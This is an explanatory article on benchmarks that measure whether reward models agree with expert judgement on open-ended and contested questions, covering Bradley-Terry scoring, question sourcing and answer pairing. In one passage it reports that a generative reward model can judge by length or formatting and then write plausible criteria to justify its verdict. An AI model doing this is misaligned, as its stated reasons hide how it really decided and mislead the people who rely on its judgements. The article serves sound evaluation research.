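# Benchmarks of open-ended questions for testing whether reward models agree with human experts

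## Reward models and questions without an answer key

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train the language model, so the kinds of answers that score highly become more common. For a sum or a piece of code, anyone can check the reward model against the correct result. A question such as whether central banks should raise their inflation targets has no such result, and the nearest available standard is the judgement of people who know the field. A benchmark of open-ended questions measures how often a reward model agrees with that judgement. It is a fixed collection of questions, each with two or more candidate answers and a label from qualified people that marks the best one. A question is open-ended if several different answers can meet it well, though some are still better than others.

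### What the scores are for

Reward models are used mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. People read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The developer then trains a copy of the language model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. A learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps. Developers use a reward model because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

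Training also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the idealised result, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The exponential amplifies small scoring errors. If a reward model wrongly scores a worse answer 0.5 above a better one and β is 4, training multiplies the odds of the worse answer against the better one by e², about 7.4.

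A simpler use of reward models, best-of-N sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 16 answers per prompt in its experiments. Developers also rank sampled answers this way to build datasets for further training.

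Reward models come in two main designs. A scalar reward model is a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes little compute to run, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that it doesn't explain why one answer beat another. A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives its score or verdict. The one that Chen, Huang and colleagues built in *RightDiff* (2026) works in four steps: it lists the differences between two answers and sorts them into material and immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers, and names a winner.

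Like a generative reward model, an LLM judge writes before it decides, but it is a general language model prompted for the job, with no special training. The distinction is not sharp, since generative reward models grew out of LLM judges, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Developers first worked on the prompts, then trained models on example judgements, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning.

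A reward model's written assessment may not show how it reached its verdict. Chen and colleagues warn that when training rewards only the correct verdict, a model can learn to judge by length or formatting and then produce plausible criteria to justify its choice. Their training scheme tries to prevent this by giving a reward only when the verdict is right and the differences the model lists match a reference list.

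No family of reward models scores highest on every benchmark. In one comparison, the scalar model ArmoRM reaches 90.4% on the older benchmark RewardBench, against 86.7% for GPT-4o as a judge and 86.1% for the larger RightDiff model. The order reverses on RM-Bench, which tests whether length or formatting sways the verdict. There RightDiff scores 76.1%, GPT-4o 72.5% and ArmoRM 67.7%. The judges in this comparison are 2024 models, so the results are poor evidence of what current judges can do.

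### The Bradley-Terry formula

Scalar reward models usually learn from pairs by way of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give about 73%, because the formula uses only the difference, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of competing answers.

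Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices more likely. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

The formula rests on the assumption that every answer has one true quality on a scale everybody shares, and that choices vary because each judge reads the scale with some random error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) expresses this as a fixed value for each answer plus a bias specific to the annotator. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable and a disagreement between two of them counts as noise around a common truth.

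Treating disagreement as error is reasonable for proofs and programs, since someone who prefers the program with a bug has probably missed the bug. It is less reasonable when people disagree because of their beliefs or experiences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats this kind of disagreement as signal and separates it from the noise caused by inattention and unclear instructions.

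Suppose 60 of 100 economists prefer answer A and 40 prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' reward scores is log(60/40), about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards A, or if 60 were certain of A and 40 equally certain of B. Collecting more pairwise choices would not distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a divided group requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

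With three answers, the formula's ranking can also contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 55 experts rank the answers A, C, B and 45 rank them C, B, A. Most prefer A to C. But C wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B, an average of 72.5%, while A wins 55% against each rival. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the fitted scores put C first. Halpern and colleagues show that, in general, such scores rank answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule based on how often an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. The standard complaint about Borda is that it favours bland answers that nobody strongly objects to, which is a real drawback on a divisive question.

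### One item of a benchmark

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, give a typical example, the question of why people go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. Answer A, from a GPT-3 model, explains that follicles on top are more sensitive to the hormone DHT and adds that the sides get less sun. Answer B, from a Reddit user, presents one recent hypothesis, in which the growing skull and muscles tighten a band of tissue across the scalp. The biology expert chose A because it covers hormonal and environmental causes, while B relies on a single theory that may be wrong. The same expert remarked that both answers leave out genetics, so the label "A" means only that A is the better of the two.

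To test a scalar reward model on the item, one feeds it the question with each answer in turn and compares the scores. If answer A scores 1.8 and answer B scores 0.9, the model agrees with the expert, who preferred A. Scores of 1.8 and 1.79 would also count as agreement, since the basic rule ignores the margin. A generative reward model or LLM judge commonly reads both answers together and picks the better one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model and the label agree, and guessing yields 50%.

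This comparison leaves out the expert's reasons, so a model that picked the expert's preferred answer because it was longer would get full credit. The label is also one person's choice, and Xu and colleagues found that experts often disagreed about such pairs.

### What checkable answers leave out

Much recent progress in training has come from tasks that a program can grade without a learned judge, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of feedback with large gains in mathematics and code, but says that it does not extend to tasks with several valid outcomes, where scores from reward models and LLM judges remain proxies for what people want. Reward models therefore matter most on tasks where answers cannot be checked automatically,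 but most tests of reward models use tasks where they can.

The common starting point was RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024 as the first toolkit for comparing reward models. Its 2,985 main items each contain a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Nearly half test reasoning by pairing correct code or mathematics with a version that contains errors. Many pairs in the chat portion contrast an answer from a strong model with one from a far weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the small model Alpaca 7B, or an answer scored 10 out of 10 with one scored 1.

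Accuracy on older test sets of human preferences topped out between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed. RewardBench was designed to use pairs with a verifiable reason for the preference, and it got clearer labels by mostly using pairs in which one answer is plainly worse.

That choice is now dated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench by 2025, and that formatting gave away which mathematical answers were correct, since correct answers were in a box and wrong ones followed a heading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on other benchmarks. Researchers, including Chen and colleagues, still report RewardBench scores.

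Later benchmarks are harder, but most test only answers that someone can verify. RewardBench 2 compares one good answer with three bad ones, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Malik and colleagues chose not to use human preference labels for RewardBench 2 because they considered them too subjective to serve as a target. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs, as concentrating on factual and logical correctness. *Open Rubric System* (2026) identifies only one of the benchmarks it uses as an open-ended test of preference, the human-preference half of a suite called PPE, and those labels come from ordinary users of a chatbot-comparison site.

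Training data is filtered in a similar way. Wang and colleagues discarded samples on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. This is sensible for their purpose, but it also removes the questions on which informed people disagree.

A reward model that is good at the checkable items may not be good at the others. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family strong in mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size on the mathematics items. Accuracy on those items seems to depend heavily on whether the underlying model can solve the problem itself, and a contested question has no solution to compute.

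A benchmark item can be easy even when its topic is contested. One RewardBench 2 prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, which historians still debate. The chosen answer sets out arguments on both sides, while the three rejected answers discuss post-war diplomacy, environmental damage and shifts in American public opinion. A reward model can therefore pick the chosen answer by identifying which one is on topic, without assessing the quality of its arguments.

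### Four ways to have no single right answer

Some questions have many equally correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should give them nearly equal scores. RewardBench 2 has 102 such prompts in a subset called Ties. The subset tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

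The answers to other questions depend on taste. Two readers can want different things from a story without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, found that many disagreements over creative requests came from differences in taste, and that others were only about layout.

The same study traces many disagreements to missing context, where the prompt allows two readings and each answer addresses a different one. "How much should I save for retirement?" has fairly definite answers once the person's age, income and country are known. The best answer may ask for these details or say what its advice depends on.

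The central case here is contested issues, on which informed people agree on the facts but weigh the reasons differently. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a closely related category, "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by argument. These include most of philosophy and parts of politics.

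The kinds overlap. For example, economists disagree about whether a city should raise its minimum wage, and the answer also depends on the city. Sorting real cases is hard too. *Diverging Preferences* reports that when three of its authors independently assigned causes to the same disagreements, their agreement was just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some answers to a question can be better than others even when the question has no single right answer. Cooper and colleagues argue that it is easier to judge an argument about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, than to judge utilitarianism itself. For example, an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is serious in general but nearly irrelevant to a defense of the theory that covers only finite cases. Both supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can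 accept that.

One of their items concerns an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique wrongly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique finds the "ought" in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model prompted as a judge, rated the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

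The people who gave these ratings built the dataset together, and they rated each critique separately. Few pairs have scores this far apart. Four raters' scores for the strength of one critique of approval voting ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores for it were between 0.27 and 0.35.

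## How the questions are written and selected

Contested questions, on which informed people disagree but can still tell a good answer from a bad one, are the hardest kind to collect because they usually have to come from someone who knows the field. Other kinds are easier to get. Chatbot users often make requests that depend on taste or lack context, and benchmark builders can write questions with many correct answers themselves. Builders mostly compromise by taking questions from chat logs, examinations, researchers, professional work or argumentative texts, and then filtering them.

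### Chat logs

Chat logs are plentiful and easy to get, and they show what people really ask. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used them to build Infinity-Chat, a set of open-ended queries for studying how similar different models' answers are. They started from WildChat, a public archive of about a million conversations between people and chatbots. They kept single-turn English queries to GPT-4 models if they were between 15 and 200 characters long and not flagged in WildChat as toxic or harmful, which left 37,426 queries.

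GPT-4o then classified each query by whether it sought meaningful information, whether it was only a greeting or a question about the chatbot, and whether it had one specific answer or several valid ones. It also corrected unclear wording. One example in its instructions, "Wht is sqr root of 64?", has a single answer, while a request for ideas on better communication at work has many. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. The other 2,500 or so were presumably greetings or gibberish.

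Jiang and colleagues labelled about 100 of the open-ended queries by hand and grouped the labels into six broad categories with 17 subcategories. GPT-4o then applied these to the full set, giving a query more than one label where several fitted, and suggested 314 further categories. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 74.7% of the time, so the shares below are rough. The last column gives the nearest of the four kinds of openness and is not part of the taxonomy.

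| Category | Share of queries | Example | Nearest kind of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% | "Generate a joke about electric vehicles." | Taste |
| Concept explanations | 23.6% | "What are the benefits of hardwood flooring over other types?" | Many correct answers |
| Analytical and interpretive questions | 22.6% | "How do global economic inequalities shape international relations?" | Partly contested |
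| Recommendations | 11.0% | "What is a good secondhand market laptop for learning Python?" | Missing context |
| Philosophical questions | 3.5% | "Is it impossible to know everything?" | Contested |
| Controversial questions | 2.5% | "Is there such a thing as a paradox of free speech?" | Contested |
| Value-laden questions | 2.3% | A request for reasons not to impose equal pay | Contested, but one-sided |
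| Decision support | 2.2% | "What is the best investment if I invest 60,000 euros?" | Missing context |

Infinity-Chat therefore contains all four kinds, but most of its queries are matters of taste. The controversial and value-laden categories together cover at most 4.8% of the queries, about 1,250. In some of those, the user asks for arguments for one side rather than a judgement, such as the case against equal pay or strong arguments for the death penalty. A good answer argues well for the side the user chose, so a reward model can recognise it without weighing the two sides.

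The length limit of 200 characters, about 35 words of English, is enough to ask for a joke but rarely enough to describe a decision and its circumstances. One user wrote, "I have an apartment that costs about $100 a month. How do I survive?" If the user had included their income, savings and country, the question might well have been too long to pass the filter.

Jiang and colleagues also asked people whether the queries were open-ended. They recruited 86 participants through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and showed each of 100 queries to three of them. By majority vote, participants judged 89% of the queries open-ended. When asked how many reasonable answers a query allowed, they chose "fewer than 3" in 19% of their judgements and "more than 20" in 35%. They often disagreed about the same query. For one, a participant chose "fewer than 3" and the other two chose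 "more than 20". The check covered only queries that GPT-4o had already called open-ended, so it doesn't measure how many open-ended queries GPT-4o misclassified as closed.

Neither GPT-4o nor the participants had to say whether a query could have a bad answer. The dataset includes "Name one meaning of life", for which almost any reply would do. Such queries are fine for studying variety, but a benchmark of expert preference needs a further filter to remove them, because experts have no basis for preferring one answer when every answer is acceptable.

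RewardBench 2 uses the same kind of log but is a very different benchmark, because Malik and colleagues wanted answers they could verify. They took about 70% of the prompts from real chats, mostly unreleased ones from the WildChat project, and used classifiers and manual checks to cut about 3,000 candidates to fewer than 1,900. For the safety questions, which come from an existing dataset, they left out the categories for subjective matters and underspecified queries because developers still argue about how a model should respond to them. Expert judgement would have been most useful on these two kinds of question.

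### Examinations and forums

Examination questions, unlike chat logs, come with a reference answer and a marking scheme by the person who set the question. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,618 questions that call for a paragraph or more in reply. Teachers and professors wrote the 592 Chinese questions, which come from practice papers for the college entrance examination and from postgraduate entrance examinations. The other 1,026 are in English and come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain-language explanations. The top-ranked forum answer to each English question served as the candidate reference.

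GPT-4o first removed questions with unclear descriptions. Fan and colleagues measured its accuracy at this task as 97%. Two annotators with relevant training then checked whether each reference contained everything needed to answer the question. If either annotator rejected the reference, the question was removed. The annotators' agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The benchmark covers 15 topics, of which technology is the largest at 11.3% and mathematics the smallest at 3.4%. Economics accounts for 8.7%. The questions in the two languages cover different topics. The Chinese examination papers cover politics, history, medicine, psychology, law and geography. Those six topics make up 36.6% of the benchmark, the same share as the Chinese questions, so the law and politics questions all come from Chinese examinations and the economics and physics questions all come from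 Reddit. If a reward model does worse on the Chinese questions, the cause could be the language, the subjects or the style of examination answers, and the benchmark can't separate them.

Requiring a complete reference answer also limits how open the questions can be. One question asks why drinking water doesn't worsen kidney stone pain. According to the reference answer, the extra fluid produces more urine, which pushes the stone out. Good answers can differ in wording, order and detail, but they all need that point, so the question is only mildly open-ended.

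A contested question would have difficulty passing the same check. An annotator could reject a reference answer that favored the opposing side, and a reference that presented both sides wouldn't show which of two opposed answers is better. Some of the politics and law questions may well be contested elsewhere, but in an exam the marking scheme determines which points count.

Fan and colleagues criticise the earlier expert-labelled set by Xu and colleagues, the source of the question about baldness, because they consider comparisons without a reference answer unreliable. This is a good objection for a question about kidney stones. But for a question such as whether to raise the inflation target, a reference answer would substitute one author's opinion for the judgement the benchmark is meant to collect.

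### Questions from specialists

Researchers who ask about their own field know which matters are unsettled and can judge the answers. On the platform SciArena, for example, researchers put questions about the scientific literature to two models and vote on the answers. Writing these questions takes up busy researchers' time, and not all of the questions are contested, because a researcher may only want a summary of recent work on a method.

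Tasks from professional practice, like the legal tasks in JudgmentBench, come with a client, a purpose and some facts, which provide context that chat queries lack. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) is an example from life-cycle assessment, the practice of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. It uses multiple-choice questions for factual tasks and a rating scale for open-ended ones, such as literature reviews and discussions of pros and cons. According to the paper, some problems in the field have no gold-standard answer, only a clear argument that is appropriate in its context. The questions are open partly because the answers depend on context and partly because there is real disagreement about method. Such a benchmark is narrow, however, and results on life-cycle assessment show little about history or ethics.

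Argumentative texts, such as the critiques in the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, let a benchmark cover contested topics without asking anyone to settle them. Of the sources, this one comes closest to contested questions. But judging a critique is a different task from judging an answer to a user's question, and a reward model could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Questions with many correct answers

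Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts for the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 with help from AI models, rather than using real user queries. They varied the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question) to get both right and wrong answers, then checked the answers by hand.

The benchmark could only use prompts for which its builder could tell whether any given answer was correct. For example, it could ask for a color of the rainbow, but not for a beautiful color.

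Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and indigo scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0, and the wrong answer pink 1.5. The model passes the accuracy part of the test because every correct answer scores higher than pink. It fails the second part because the arbitrary gap between two correct answers, red and indigo, is 1.0, while the gap between indigo and pink is only 0.5. The subset's score is a weighted combination of the two parts.

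So Ties covers only the first kind of openness, and each of its items has an answer key that lists several correct answers. A strong preference between two good answers counts as a fault on a Ties item. Contested questions require nearly the opposite, because an expert may have a reason to prefer one of two defensible answers, and the reward model should predict which one.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests ways of guiding LLM judges, leaves out the Ties section of RewardBench 2 because its format doesn't fit an evaluation with one good answer and three bad ones. That leaves 1,763 of the 1,865 items, so two published averages for RewardBench 2 may not cover the same questions.

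### Difficulty without an answer key

Benchmark builders can easily measure the difficulty of a question that has an answer key by running several models on it and counting how many get it wrong. For questions without a key, they need another way to estimate difficulty.

One substitute is the number of parts a question has. *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark of planning and related skills, drew on Researchy Questions, a collection of English queries that each come with a standard plan for breaking the query into steps, and sampled 300 whose plans had more than five steps. Counting steps is quick and needs no expert, but it measures breadth rather than how much experts would disagree. Organising a wedding takes far more than five steps, few of which would divide experts, while a two-step question about whether to approve a drug with a rare fatal side effect could divide them sharply.

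A better way to make a question hard is to make its considerations conflict, so that no answer can satisfy all of them. The drug question is hard because approving the drug would help most patients and kill a few. To answer it well, a model has to say how much each consideration should count in this case and why, since the facts are not in dispute and listing them is not enough.

Experts have to judge whether the conflict is real. The reviewers for LFQA-E checked references, which tests whether a question is answerable but not whether it is difficult. To check difficulty, two experts could each write down a recommendation and their reasons before seeing any model's answer. If they recommend the same thing and both consider the alternative indefensible, the question isn't contested. If neither can describe a bad answer, the question is probably a matter of taste.

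Builders can also discard questions on which all models answer alike, since near-identical answers give an expert nothing to choose between. But models can answer alike even on very open questions. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time." The answers formed two main clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. They also measured how similar the answers from 42 models were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one participant thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. These models were from 2025 and earlier, but the difference is small enough that agreement among models is weak evidence that a question is closed.

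That measure compares numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, and it can miss what matters on a contested question. Essays for and against a carbon tax share most of their vocabulary, so they may score as similar. Comparing their recommendations and reasons would be safer. Even then, a shared recommendation may come from similar training data, so an expert should review the question before anyone discards it.

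### A worked example

The following question is an invented illustration and belongs to no existing benchmark. Its starting point is "What is the rate of Sweden's carbon tax?", which has an answer that anyone can look up. "Should countries tax carbon?" is contested, but a sensible reply would begin by asking which country. A usable version might read:

> A country of five million people exports most of its industrial output. Its neighbours put no price on carbon. The government has decided to put a price on emissions from its 60 largest plants. Should it use a tax or tradable permits, and why?

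With a tax, the government sets the price of each tonne and companies decide how much to emit. With tradable permits, the government sets the total and companies buy and sell the right to emit, so the market sets the price.

*At least two positions are defensible.* A tax gives companies a price they can plan around, whereas a market with 60 participants may have little trade and unstable prices. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that when the government doesn't know what it will cost to cut emissions, a tax does better than permits if each extra tonne does about the same harm regardless of the total. That is roughly true of one small country's carbon emissions. Permits, however, fix the total, which matters if the country has promised a specific reduction. The government can also give exporters some permits free, which reduces their costs but keeps the incentive to cut, since a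 company can sell any permit it doesn't use.

*A bad answer is still possible.* An answer that recommends permits because a cap would stop factories from moving abroad is wrong, since both policies raise costs at home and the neighbours charge nothing. A subtler mistake is to cite the neighbours' inaction as a reason for one policy without asking whether the other has the same problem. An economist should notice this, but an untrained reader may not.

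*A search does not settle it.* A search will find tax rates, other countries' experience and textbook lists of advantages, but not how much price stability this government should give up to be sure of its total. The question meets this criterion least clearly, because a model could rearrange a textbook list into a respectable answer. One remedy is to write a second version with 3 plants instead of 60. A permit market with three participants would barely function, so a good answer should shift towards the tax, while a recited list would stay the same.

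*There is enough context.* A question needs enough facts to support a definite recommendation, but not so many that only one recommendation is reasonable. This one gives the country's size, its dependence on exports, the neighbours' policy and the number of plants, and makes clear that the country has already decided to price carbon. It omits whether the country has a binding emissions target, and an economist might reasonably object to that. Adding a target would strengthen the case for permits, perhaps so much that the question would no longer be contested.

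*An expert can state reasons for a preference.* One economist might prefer an answer that recommends the tax because it deals with the thin permit market, while another might prefer an answer that recommends permits because it explains how to protect exporters. Either could say which fact would change their mind. If they could say only that one answer reads better, the question would be measuring taste.

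Infinity-Chat's filter checks only whether a query has several valid answers. LFQA-E's screening checks that a question is clear and answerable, but it also requires a complete reference answer, which makes questions with two defensible positions less likely to pass. Both sets would need further selection before they could serve as benchmarks of contested questions.

### Contamination and the range of questions

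Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark material. It is a risk even for contested questions, which have no answer key to memorise. A Reddit thread shows the question, the competing answers and the votes, so a reward model trained on it could reproduce the voters' ranking without assessing the answers.

To reduce the chance that models had already seen the questions in LFQA-E, Fan and colleagues used forum questions less than six months old and took examination questions from PDF files of local papers that nobody had posted online. They avoided the real college entrance examination because it is widely available. LFQA-E is now public, however, so a model trained since its release may have seen all of it.

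Borrowing questions from other benchmarks creates a second problem. Many items in *RewardBench* (2024) come from earlier evaluation sets such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which developers also use to test the language models they train. If a reward model's benchmark score then predicts how well the trained language model does, the reason may be that both tests share prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore compared the RewardBench 2 prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. A newly written question like the one about carbon pricing does not come from an old thread or benchmark, though any large model will have been trained on the textbooks that the question draws on.

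Fresh questions can still cover a narrow range of languages, countries or subjects. Infinity-Chat is entirely in English, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrepresent other languages, cultures and regions. LFQA-E covers two languages, but its law questions come from one country's examinations, and philosophy isn't among its named topics. Good answers to legal and political questions are the most likely to differ between countries, so a reward model that agrees with experts from one country may not agree with experts from another.

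The writer's views also limit which answers can do well. The carbon question assumes that the government should put a price on emissions. An economist who would rather regulate the plants directly, or wait for the neighbours to act, would hold neither of the two positions offered and might mark down every answer that accepts the premise. Reviewers from opposing camps would probably notice such an assumption, but recruiting them is expensive, and a small field may not have many.

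## How candidate answers are generated and paired

Benchmark builders usually choose a pool of language models, sample answers from each, discard the unusable ones and pair the rest. They then randomise the order within each pair, since judges often favour an answer because of its position. The pairing largely determines how hard the benchmark is, because the same question can yield one pair that almost any reward model ranks correctly and another that experts disagree on.

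### Sampling and filtering

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) collects researchers' votes on answers to questions about the scientific literature. For each question, it draws two models at random from a pool of 47. Both models receive the same 30 passages and abstracts from papers, so neither can win through a better search. They write in plain text, without bold type or bullet points, and another model evens out remaining differences in format, because voters tend to reward formatting.

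Builders can also take several answers from each model. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per prompt from each of 20 models to build a creative writing benchmark. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, to 0.8 so that one model's five answers would differ.

The answers in a large pool may still share the same conclusion, however. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared essays by five leading models with those by the human contributors to 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer trying to be sterile, while only two of the nine human writers did.

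Asking the models for varied essays helped, but each model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%. A builder who asks 20 models the carbon-price question may therefore get 20 versions of one hedged recommendation. Telling each model which position to defend is safer. Kim and colleagues similarly gave a model one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective.

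Ying and colleagues then ran an automated screen that removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. This makes sense for a test of literary quality, but on contested policy questions it could remove too much, since spotting a false premise in a fluent answer is part of the expert's job.

### More pairs than anyone can label

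Each of m answers can form a pair with m − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

Four answers give 6 pairs, and the 100 answers that Ying and colleagues sampled for each prompt give 4,950 before filtering.

Comparing every pair of answers is practical when a rule decides the winner. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes 600 combinations of a legal question and a set of retrieved documents. Each combination has six comparisons, the number that four answers would give. The rule checks whether the model was right to attempt an answer, then whether the documents support the answer, then whether it is correct and complete. About two-thirds of the 3,600 comparisons ended in a tie, which left 1,220 pairs.

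People are much slower, so they can label only a fraction of the possible pairs unless each question has few answers. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) collected short arguments on controversial topics. The 879 arguments for the claim that social media does more harm than good make 385,881 possible pairs. The researchers wanted at least 15 annotators for each pair they used, and they had about 14,000 pairs labelled across all topics. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, uses an automated judge to compare nine systems on 40 queries, which makes 1,440 pairs. People labelled 80 of them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) keeps every pair but has only three reports per question, so its 200 questions need 600 comparisons.

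Many of the missing pairs would have added little. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they usually prefer A to C. This held in 96.2% of the 892 triplets that Toledo and colleagues could check. Pairs that share an answer are also not independent evidence. If a reward model badly overrates one answer out of 100, it could get up to 99 pairs wrong because of that one mistake.

### How far apart the two answers should be

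Experts agree on the label when one answer is far better than the other, but almost any reward model also picks the better answer, so the pair does little to distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one. Pairs of closer quality can distinguish them, but experts disagree about which answer is better.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows roughly how many experts need to label a pair. When two answers' scores differ by 3, one label is usually enough. When they differ by 1, it takes around ten experts for the majority to be right 95% of the time. When they differ by 0.2, only 55% of experts choose the better answer, and it takes about 270 experts to reach the same 95%. Few fields could supply that many experts for one pair, so benchmark builders usually look for pairs with moderate score differences.

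Toledo and colleagues first asked annotators about each argument separately and scored it by the share who would recommend it for a speech. They then paired only arguments whose scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher-scoring argument won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found substantial disagreement among experts too, with two experts who judged the same pair of research reports choosing differently about 29% of the time.

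Other benchmarks set a maximum score gap between paired answers. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) scored research reports out of 100 and rejected pairs more than 10 points apart, or 30 points where the scoring was coarser. They also required the two reports' lengths to be within 10% of each other, excluding web addresses. Only 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four remained.

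LLM judges assigned the scores in that benchmark using rubrics. Reviewers who had doctorates or were in doctoral programmes then removed the items on which their own assessment completely contradicted the judge's. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the clearest disagreements between LLM judges and qualified people, so the benchmark may make LLM judges look better than they are.

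### Random pairs and deliberately worse answers

Random pairing, as on SciArena, fairly represents the choices users face and doesn't depend on anyone's theory of quality. It also wastes some of the experts' time. In 11% of SciArena's 20,832 votes, the researcher picked no winner, either calling a tie or judging both answers bad.

A benchmark builder who needs a clear winner can instead produce a worse answer on purpose. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy, pairs a counsellor's original reply with a deliberately worse one from a language model, and discards model replies that are trivially poor. Three licensed practitioners separately judged 200 of the pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. JudgmentBench, the set of legal tasks, also includes answers deliberately produced at three quality levels.

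The labels are easy to produce and fairly reliable, but the method of making an answer worse can leave detectable signs in the text. In PRMB a person wrote every winner and a model wrote every loser, so a reward model could score well just by recognising machine-written text. Taking winners and losers from the same models would remove that clue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that if every rejected answer in the training data is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format but nothing about subtle truthfulness. A benchmark built from equally obvious pairs would not reveal this problem.

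### Matching the answers: WritingPreferenceBench

Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench to test how well reward models judge writing when errors and length don't reveal the better answer. It has 1,800 pairs of answers, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fan fiction to product manuals and argumentative essays. The stated aim was for both answers in a pair to be grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length.

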